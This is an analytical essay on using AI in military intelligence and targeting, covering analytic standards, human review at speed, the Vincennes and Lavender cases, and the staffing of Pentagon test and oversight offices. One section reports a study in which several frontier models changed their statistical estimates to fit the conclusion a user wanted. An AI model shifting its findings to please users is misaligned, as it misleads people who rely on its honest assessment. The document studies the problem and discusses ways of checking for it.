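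**Alternatives.** Analysts have to weigh other explanations and name the signs that would make them more or less likely. A model can help by listing a dozen explanations in a minute, including some the analyst has not thought of. For example, the brigade might be on exercise, replacing another unit or bluffing. But a model can also add a paragraph of alternatives to a finished draft, dismissing each in a sentence, without anyone having considered them. A reviewer can tell the difference by asking what evidence would distinguish an exercise from an attack, and whether anyone looked for it.

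The other five standards are mostly easier to check. A model can compare a new draft with everything the agency has published on the subject and point out changed judgements, which analysts are supposed to explain but can easily miss.

### When the analyst wants a particular answer

Objectivity depends partly on how the analyst words the question. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested how far the wording of a request could change a model's conclusion given the same evidence. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others, and built in a price rise of 7–10% in three of six departments and none in the rest. The rise averaged about 4.2% across all departments. They gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which could write and run their own statistical code.

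The researchers gave each model three versions of the request. One asked it to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and the third asked for help to show that they did not. The researchers ran each version 30 times (15 for Google's models, which cost far more to run) and repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, producing 2,160 answers. GPT-5.2, one of the 14 models tested, extracted the conclusions without being told which model or request had produced them, and a human assistant checked a sample of 46.

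The models that gave the most accurate estimates when asked neutrally generally changed them the most when the user wanted to show no rise. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and easier to sway. An agency that buys the model with the best benchmark scores could therefore get the one most easily swayed by what its analysts hope to find.

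Part of this has an innocent explanation, since a capable assistant may reasonably read "I want to show" as a request for an advocate's brief and write one. Allen and Peterson reply that such an assistant could present the findings favourably but should not change the estimate, and that is clearly the right standard for intelligence analysis. Steadiness is not enough by itself, because a model that reported no price rise whatever the request would be steady and always wrong. The models tested are no longer the newest, and 14 is a small number for establishing a trend, so the finding is better treated as a reason to test each new model than as a general rule.

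An analyst can easily apply this test by asking the AI whether the brigade is preparing to attack, then asking for the case that it is, then for the case that it is not. If the probabilities in the three answers differ widely, the wording of the request is influencing an estimate that should depend on the evidence. Testers can do the same with questions whose answers they know, using three times the computing and almost no extra labour. An analyst who already knows what the boss wants to hear could still keep only the convenient answer, so somebody else has to be able to see the requests.

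### What makes people believe a wrong answer

Analysts also have to notice when the model is wrong, and how the software presents an answer affects whether they do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 48 attempts, people accepted 33 of its 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. Asking it follow-up questions hardly helped.

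The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which gave right answers to four and wrong answers to the other four. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The questions were hard enough that in a trial run fewer than half of people got them right unaided.

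Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. People who had links to sources relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though explanations raised reliance on right answers by more. People trusted wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. Both explanations and sources made people more confident.

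The participants were members of the public answering trivia questions, with a tool that was wrong half the time and no career at stake. Trained analysts may do better, or they may do worse with a tool that is nearly always right, because they will get out of the habit of checking. Even so, the result is a good reason to design analysts' software to show the passage from the original report beside each claim, and the model's reasoning only when the analyst asks for it. That reasoning explains why the answer might be correct, but it is not necessarily a record of how the model reached the answer, so it cannot replace weighing the alternatives.

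Sources help only if people open them. In the first study, people checked sources 30 times and still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in four of those cases.

### Twenty claims on one page

Checking every claim may take the analyst longer than writing the page by hand. Suppose the model's one-page draft on the brigade contains 20 factual claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Such pages would contain one false claim on average, and 64% of them would contain at least one.

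The judgement depends on three of the twenty claims: that the unit is the brigade the analyst thinks it is, that its fuel trucks have arrived, and that it stayed after its exercise was due to end. Five more affect how confident the analyst should be. The other twelve are background, such as the commander's name and the size of the nearest town.

The analyst should start with the three claims. There is a 14% chance that at least one is false. If checking takes five minutes a claim and catches nine errors in ten, fifteen minutes of work reduces that chance to about 1.5%. Spending the same time on the commander's biography would leave it at 14%. Where several claims rest on one report, the analyst should check that report early, because if it is wrong, all of those claims lose their support.

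| Step | Claims | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts the page from a dozen reports, and software confirms that every cited report exists | 20 | 10 |
| Read the original for the claims that carry the judgement | 3 | 15 |
| Read the original for the claims that affect confidence | 5 | 25 |
| Delete eight background claims and check the rest | 12 | 20 |
| Skim the reports that the draft does not cite | – | 20 |
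| Total | | 90 |

If writing the page by hand takes 150 minutes, the analyst saves an hour. Deleting background claims saves the most time, because deleted claims need no checking, and it usually improves the page. An analyst who keeps all 20 claims and checks them all needs 130 minutes and saves only 20 minutes. If each check takes eight minutes, which is plausible when the originals are long, in a foreign language or on another network, the total rises to 190 minutes, longer than writing the page by hand. Checking all 20 claims saves time only if each check takes less than six minutes.

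The last step in the table is the easiest to skip, because nothing on the page prompts it. Analysts who write by hand have read the dozen reports and know what is in them. If they only check the claims in an AI draft, they know that the page is accurate, but not that it left out the report of the brigade's field hospital being packed up.

If the analyst finds errors in two of the first eight claims, the draft is probably worse than usual, since that would happen by chance in only about 6% of drafts. Throwing the draft away and writing the analysis without AI is then safer.

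In the Chinese ship case, the whole report depended on one claim, the identity of the cargo. A specialist could have compared it with the manifest before anyone launched an aircraft. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that there are no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when the military identifies and selects targets.

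### Five proposed safeguards

A researcher within the intelligence community has argued that such cases reflect a broader change in how analysts reason. Earlier technology gave analysts more material or processed it faster, but they still did the reasoning themselves. A language model influences the reasoning itself, including how analysts frame a question and which explanations occur to them, before there is any draft to check. Its fluent answers make people overrate their own understanding, push different analysts towards the same mainstream view, and replace some of the arguments with senior colleagues that junior analysts learn from.

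The argument is largely persuasive. The hospital experiment supports the part about framing, although in that experiment the user framed the question for the model. The claim that such models cannot think or produce new knowledge is out of date, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it. If anything, a model that reasons well and whose habits spread to every analyst in the building has more influence than one that cannot reason. Five recommendations follow from the argument.

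| Recommendation | Cost | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts | Small if software records it, large if analysts mark sentences by hand | Possible on government networks, impossible for an idea that an analyst reads and rewrites |
| Keep dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques compulsory | Hours of staff time for each product | Mostly of form, since a model can write the dissent |
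| Use several models together with human judgement | Little computing, some time to reconcile the answers | Easy to build into the software |
| Train analysts in AI's limits | A few hours each a year | Attendance is easy to enforce, understanding needs a test |
| Keep audit logs, validate outputs and review failures | Storage is cheap, reviewers are expensive | Possible, since agencies must evaluate products anyway |

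Recording AI's contribution automatically is better than relying on analysts to mark it. Commanders would certainly have wanted a mark on the report about the ship, but a rule requiring a warning on reports based solely on AI was formally in force at the time, and a rule that depends on a hurried analyst's memory will fail again. The mark will also become less useful as AI spreads, because once every platform has an AI coworker, every report will carry it. By then it would be more helpful to mark the claims that nobody has checked against an original source. Readers could act on that, and analysts would have a reason to delete claims they had no time to verify.

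Compulsory dissent is the recommendation most likely to become a formality. A reviewer can prevent this by questioning the analyst in person, without access to the model. For an important product, ten minutes of questioning takes less time than a written exercise and is much harder to fake.

Using several models is inexpensive, but their agreement is weak evidence when they draw on the same reports. Disagreement is more informative because it shows the analyst which points to check.

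The other recommendations are worth adopting only if the fifth is too. Directive 203 already requires agencies to grade products and, since a later amendment, to train analysts in the standards every year, so ODNI could extend both duties to cover AI without creating a new office. Evaluators would take a random sample of reports, open the logs, and trace each main judgement back to its sources. An agency may already be doing this in secret.

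### Could software apply the standards more evenly?

People do not apply the standards evenly either. The National Intelligence University found that Directive 203 never defined its confidence levels, so analysts and agencies use them inconsistently. One office's "moderate confidence" may be another's "high". Human evaluators also see only a selection of products, get tired, and know whose work they are marking. Software could check every draft against the same list before publication and return it in seconds. This would clearly help with the mechanical rules, so an agency should adopt it for those whatever it thinks about AI drafting.

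The explanations an analyst considered and their doubts about sources usually stay in a notebook or in memory when the report is finished. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI tools could record each of those steps as the work goes on, giving auditors more than they have ever had. That answers the complaint about lost sourcing records if the log captures what the analyst and the software did, such as which documents they opened and when. A log that the model writes afterwards is another explanation, with the weaknesses found in the trial with 308 people.

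Analysts disagree about whether the greater danger is too much change or too little. Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, warns in *Judgment Under Tempo* (September 2026) that platforms which reward speed erode restraint unnoticed because they cause no immediate errors. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published the same month, the former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier argues for radical change and warns that the agencies risk becoming obsolete before they know it. Policymakers cannot judge between these views from intelligence reports alone. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and sense-making, and few of them will ever see the sources.

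Consistent grading helps only if the shared standard is right, because a model that accepts thin sourcing will accept it in every office. The CIA also plans to have its AI coworkers both draft key judgements and check drafts against the standards, and a model that misreads a report while drafting may well misread it again while grading. The agency could use a different vendor's model for the grading, and have human evaluators grade a random sample of the same reports without seeing the software's marks. If the two sets of marks agree on probability words but differ on sourcing and alternatives, the agency will know that it can leave the first standard to the software but not the other two.

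## Keeping human review effective at high speed

An evaluator can spend an hour grading a finished intelligence report, but an officer who approves targets in a fast campaign may have only seconds. Armed forces present that officer as their main safeguard against the software's mistakes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 post on X in which Admiral Cooper of US Central Command wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but he did not explain what the human does in those seconds.

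A reviewer can catch an error only if they have time to look, can see something the software did not use, and can refuse without getting into trouble. A reviewer who works from the software's summary will miss its mistakes however long they take. The refusal rate gives a rough test of whether review is working. If 10% of nominations are wrong and a reviewer rejects 1% of all nominations, the reviewer has caught at most one error in ten.

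### Time and attention

Army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, Probasco reports, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. One approver would have 3.6 seconds for each. Checking the latest image and the site's history might take five minutes. At that rate, 1,000 decisions would take 5,000 minutes of work, enough to occupy about 83 people for the full hour. If each person could concentrate for only 45 minutes of the hour, about 111 people would be needed. The 18th Airborne Corps's cell of 20 could spend 72 seconds on each decision if its members did nothing else.

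The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is more reasonable than it sounds because dismissals take less time. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on every nomination and another five minutes on each of the 200 they want to strike, 25 people can handle 1,000 an hour. The corps has also held check-ups called "1,000 decisions an hour" to deal with the models' mistakes, General Cogbill said in 2024, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications staff. Those check-ups would be a good occasion to time the reviewers as well.

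No known campaign has come near that pace. Five-minute checks on the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would have taken 83 hours, which eleven people could cover in one eight-hour shift. A command that cannot check each target for five minutes at 1,000 targets a day lacks about eleven trained people, or recent images for them to examine.

Reviewers may stop paying attention before they run out of time. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary for the US Army War College, repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. A simple calculation supports only part of this. Suppose targeting software is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers miss one error in ten, so one wrong target gets through in every 1,000. A better version is wrong 0.5% of the time, but reviewers relax and miss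 three errors in ten, so 1.5 get through. If the next version is wrong only 0.1% of the time, one gets through even if reviewers miss every error, the same as at the start. In this example, the danger is greatest at the middle stage, when the software is reliable enough for reviewers to relax but still makes enough errors to need their attention.

### What 236 cadets did with wrong advice

Researchers have seldom tested soldiers for automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course who took the survey in May 2025, and 45% of the students invited completed it. The public group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

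Participants judged whether an aircraft on a screen was friendly or hostile by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They answered, saw a teammate's advice (except in one of the nine conditions), and could then change their answer. The researchers described the teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing, but made the advice right or wrong at random regardless of the description.

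Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give about twice these rates for both groups without explaining why, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact figures. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. Labelling the adviser as well tested hardly affected the public, but cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds with that label and 4.6% when the adviser was labelled as not well tested.

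To count errors, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong, as a share of those rounds, adjusted for background | 18% | 8% |

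The first two percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate how easily people were misled. The last row gives the rate that matters to a commander. When the AI was wrong, about one in twelve cadets and more than one in six members of the public switched to its answer.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the researchers must have counted roughly nine in ten of those as aversion. But cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, which suggests that most of them had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. These figures therefore do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups turned down good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

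The cadets were also better at the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Even so, the cadets were students doing a simple puzzle with nothing at stake, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which chatbots became common. The experiment also could not measure whether people overlook what the software fails to flag, which is the main danger with an intercept filter.

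The most useful finding is that cadets followed advice labelled "tested" nearly twice as often as untested advice, even though it was wrong just as often in the experiment. An officer in a force with honest labels should favour tested advice, so a false or outdated label will mislead well-trained people more than careless ones, who ignore it. After a model update, "tested" may describe a version that nobody uses any more. A better label would give the version, the date and a specific result, such as "wrong in 3 of 300 daylight images, not tested in snow".

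### Specialists against a ten-second clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience, on a task from their own field. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had a 10-second countdown. The AI estimates came from a real algorithm, which was very accurate on about half of the images and well off on many of the others.

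With the AI's help, the specialists' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a laboratory uses the estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test, and the researchers took 25% as the threshold. In 38 of 560 cases (7%) a specialist moved with a mistaken AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, and in 29 cases a specialist moved with a correct AI the other way. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of these specialists may have changed their minds for other reasons. Still, the AI seems to have put slightly more cases on the wrong side of the threshold than it corrected. A command that measured only average accuracy could overlook the same problem in its targeting.

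The AI misled specialists equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each, though with so few cases the study could have missed a moderate effect. Their mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points off compared with 19.4 without it, and they gave the AI's estimate more weight. A countdown differs from the pressure of a long queue, and ten seconds is still nearly three times what a lone approver would have for each decision at 1,000 an hour. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less, which protects them from its mistakes but can also lead them to ignore good advice.

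### The *Vincennes* and Lavender

People under pressure can also overlook correct information from a machine. The usual example is the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 while fighting Iranian gunboats. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft's altitude rising throughout, while a crew member was telling the captain that it was descending. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the report supports neither Kahn and colleagues, who write that the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this, nor Kreps, who writes that it misidentified the aircraft.

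The mistake had started a few minutes earlier, when an operator picked up a military identification code and announced an F-14 fighter. He had not moved his equipment's search area along with the airliner, so the code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. One officer suggested that the supposed fighter might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label. The investigators thought the man who reported the descent had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

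The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, while also directing a gun battle. The investigators wrote that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer system. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude would have been decisive, since the false altitude reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The computer system may also have contributed to the error. *The Vicennes incident*, by researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, examines whether the crew confused the airliner with another aircraft because of swapped computer-assigned track numbers.

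Radars on two nearby American frigates showed the airliner in level flight or climbing, according to unnamed officials in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. The captain had tactical command of both frigates, and checking with either one might have exposed the error.

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system, describe the opposite failure. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how closely they matched the profile of a militant, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes an officer who called the human reviewer a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. Fortune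 (2024) could not verify their accounts, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the error figure did not come from an independent audit.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. A spokesman added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target, according to SpaceWar. Neither statement gives the length of a review. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Other researchers have become more critical. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) which finds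 that Lavender violates the law of war.

What the reviewers checked matters more than the disputed number of seconds they spent. If a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, that is 3,700 people. If nearly all of those people were men, checking that the target is a man would catch almost none of the mistakes, even if the check took an hour. Lack of time would not have been a good excuse for such a limited check. Spending five minutes on each of 37,000 names takes about 3,100 hours, or a month's work for thirteen people. Five minutes is probably too short to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group, but it is long enough to find some of the people who clearly do not.

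If the officers' account is right, automation bias is only part of the explanation. They say they knew the system made mistakes and approved its list anyway, because the army had given sweeping permission to do so. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, suggests a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the process gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Training reviewers would do little about such a policy. Logs of how long each approval took and how many names reviewers rejected would show which account is right, but none appear to be public.

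Telling people to trust machines less might have helped in Gaza but would have made things worse on the *Vincennes*. Reviewers in both cases needed to look at the evidence itself, which was a person's actual conduct in Gaza and an altitude reading on the *Vincennes*.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reviewers can commit to their own answer before they see the software's. The West Point volunteers and the pathologists all did this, and some still gave way to wrong advice. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows whether answering first helps. Rosbach and colleagues leave such "cognitive forcing", or designs that make people think before they accept advice, to future research. Answering first also uses up much of the time the software saves. To save time, reviewers could answer only the most important question before seeing the software's answer, such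 as what a building appears to be used for in the latest image. An armed force could test whether answering first helps by running an exercise in which half of its reviewers see the nomination first and the other half see the image first.

**Planting known errors.** After release, a staff can keep planting wrong nominations by mixing them into the daily queue. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. The *Vincennes* investigators recommended a version of this for live missile exercises, in which some drones would fly like airliners close to simulated attackers, but their recommendation isn't evidence that the method works. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported a related complaint from Congress's auditors that operational tests of Aegis had lacked the kind of stress training that might have prepared its crews.

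Planting known errors lets a staff estimate how many errors its reviewers catch. With 20 planted errors a day among 1,000 nominations, it has 140 results after a week. If reviewers caught 126 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 84% and 94%. Planting may also keep reviewers alert. If one nomination in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 a day sees a real error about once every ten days. With ten reviewers sharing the list, each would also see about two planted errors a day. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as an outdated database entry, or reviewers will learn to spot them. The software must also remove them all before the list reaches a firing unit, and testers should treat that function as safety-critical.

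**Sampling for deep review.** A separate reviewer can take a few approved targets at random and spend an hour on each. This prevents only the errors in the sample, but it measures the whole process, including kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant as tests. Reviewing ten targets a day covers 300 in a month, and if none is wrong, the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take ten months at the same pace, again with no errors found.

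Reviewing a sample works when there is a right answer. Pfaff distinguishes puzzles, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, from mysteries, such as what an enemy commander intends. An hour's work can settle a puzzle, but a reviewer can judge a plan or prediction only by whether the reasoning was sound, since a good plan may fail and a bad one may succeed. Pfaff would judge people and software together by how well they update their understanding of the situation as conditions change, which is sensible but much harder to score.

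**Training.** The West Point results are the best evidence for training, but they do not show what kind. Cadets knew more about AI than the public, but neither that knowledge nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice in the experiment. Of the three factors, only being at West Point did. The difference could come from military training, how the academy selects its students or how they approached the exercise. Guthrie, writing for the Australian Army, fears that staff will become "validators rather than thinkers" and wants them to practise challenging the software's output. That seems right, though he offers no experiment. The *Vincennes* case is a reason not to rely on general competence. The investigators judged the ship adequately trained for its missions, but recommended that the Navy train crews for fighting among civilian aircraft.

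Reviewers can sort, rank and dismiss items at the software's pace and slow down only before a strike, which can't be undone. No experiment has tested this for targeting, but the pathologists' larger errors under the countdown give it some support. Delay does little harm when the target is a building, which will still be there in an hour. It may let a missile launcher escape, and in self-defence it may be impossible. The airliner was approaching the *Vincennes* at five or six miles a minute. For such cases the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted officers to confirm any critical report that arrives just before firing, and the main display to show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and each check would take seconds.

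Kreps instead proposes sorting identifications by the software's confidence. High-confidence ones could authorise immediate action, medium ones would go to a person and low ones would need more intelligence. This would save a great deal of time, but nobody would check the high-confidence identifications that are wrong, which can result from an out-of-date database entry. Commanders would do better to match review to the possible harm, as with testing, and use the software's confidence only to decide what people review first. Her suggestion of giving several units the same inputs and comparing their decisions is more useful, because it would show whether review depends on who is on duty.

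Most of these remedies require few enough resources to be used together. A headquarters that receives 1,000 nominations a day and wants to strike 200 of them might plan its reviewers' time like this.

| Task | Number a day | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at every nomination | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8.3 |
| Full check before a strike, with the reviewer's own answer first | 200 | 5 minutes | 16.7 |
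| Planted errors | 20 | 5 minutes | 1.7 |
| Deep review of approved targets chosen at random | 10 | 1 hour | 10.0 |
| Total | | | 36.7 |

That is one shift's work for five people. At 1,000 nominations an hour, the same quick looks and full checks would occupy 25 people around the clock. The planted errors and deep reviews would still take about twelve hours a day, because how much reviewers learn from them depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of targets.

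## Who does the verifying: staff, independence and oversight

Five people can review one headquarters' targets in a shift, but somebody also has to test the software, approve its updates and read the monitoring results for every tool in the force. This work grows as the force adopts more tools. Suppose a test office can assess 40 tools a year and receives 40 requests in the first year, 60 in the second and 90 in the third. By the end of the third year, 70 tools are waiting, and the newest will wait 21 months, by which time its vendor will probably have replaced the model several times. The office can avoid such a queue only by hiring more testers or reducing the work each test requires.

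Outsiders could judge whether an organisation is keeping up from four figures, none of which need reveal how a weapon works.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators per fielded system | Full-time testers divided by all systems in use | Counting only the systems on an oversight list |
| Length of the test queue | Median days from a complete request to the start of the test | Units that have given up asking |
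| Share of systems monitored | Systems with a result that somebody read in the past month, divided by all in use | Counting plans to monitor |
| Power to stop a release | Releases that testers blocked or narrowed in a year, and how often a superior overruled them | Testers who object only when they expect to win |

The last indicator needs some arithmetic to interpret. If one release in ten has a serious fault and testers catch four in five of those faults, they should stop about four releases in every 50. The chance that they stop none is under 2%. If an office approves 50 releases in a row, then either its vendors are unusually good or its testers probably cannot block a release.

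### Ten projects out of 378

GAO published an audit of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy on 14 October 2026. The term covers the department's methods for making AI safe and trustworthy, which officials introduced partly because they thought trust would speed adoption. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including Special Operations Command, two intelligence agencies and all the armed services except the Coast Guard, according to a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An official from each answered questions about one AI project.

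Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. A team that looks for risks usually finds some, so this is an encouraging sign that those teams looked. The other four teams may have had simple tools or may not have looked. Four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's six responsible-AI tenets. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, the audit's director, Alissa Czyz, told NPR in a story KJZZ carried. One tenet is about working with allies on global norms, so a project could ignore it and still be well tested.

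Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. This is more worrying, because changes in the enemy or the data can make a tool fail even if it passed every test. The other seven expected monitoring. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

The ten projects are a tiny sample of the department's AI uses. It had reported 378 by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The auditors did not choose the ten at random, and they warned against generalising. Even in a random sample, three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The officials also answered between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's January memorandum and the war with Iran.

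The audit's findings about staff do not depend on the survey. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's AI office, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April.

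Three people for 378 uses is 126 each, but the services and agencies do most of the testing, while the division writes guidance and supplies tools. The shortage therefore leaves the services and agencies with less help. The division's working council, where the services compare methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and Air Force officials had trouble learning from others while they built their own oversight. A Marine Corps official reported that the division's tools were not available on classified networks, where mistakes in intelligence and targeting do the most damage.

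The Pentagon agreed by email to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too short to judge its progress, although the officials' doubts about hiring are a poor sign. An older problem also makes it impossible to calculate the first indicator in the table. In a separate review, GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, and the department estimates that it will complete one of the remaining steps in March 2027. Until it has defined and identified that workforce, it cannot say how many people are available to evaluate AI.

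### The cuts to the testing office

In 1983, Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to supervise operational tests independently. Earlier failures included rifles that jammed in Vietnam and an air-defence gun, the Sergeant York, that did badly in tests. The armed services run most of the tests, but the director's staff judge whether the plans are adequate and interpret the results. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The office also wrote the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI.

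On 27 May 2025, Hegseth limited the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

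It has since regained some posts. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the numbers by area.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

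The posts in the first column add up to 89, which is 37 short of 126. The missing posts probably belonged to two directorates that the office abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies. The office, which is responsible for testing AI, therefore seems to have lost the unit most likely to specialise in it.

The office supervised 265 weapon programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 a year later. That is 2.1 programs per authorised civilian post before the staff cut and 3.8 after it. Had the list stayed at 265, the figure would be 5.9. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to supervise them. Because the office can shorten its own list, the number of evaluators should be compared with all the systems in use.

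The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the office now lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Ending the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that stores the office's test data, cut staff off from those data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work. But GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

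Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that no public evidence links the cuts to a faulty weapon in the hands of troops. This is only mildly reassuring, because faults in new weapons can take years to appear and the people who would have documented them are gone.

The office already oversaw few fast-track programs, which matter most for AI because they are designed for speed. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Staff feared that the services would use the fast-track route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

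The public can also see less. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, and reading them now requires a Pentagon access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is reasonable for future reports, but it does not justify removing old ones, which any competent foreign service will have copied years ago.

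Congress has pushed back, with little effect so far. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, including contracts with outside research centres. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth that he was not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Both are Democrats, but most of their evidence came from GAO. Lawmakers had also ordered a report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law, but the office had not delivered it by May.

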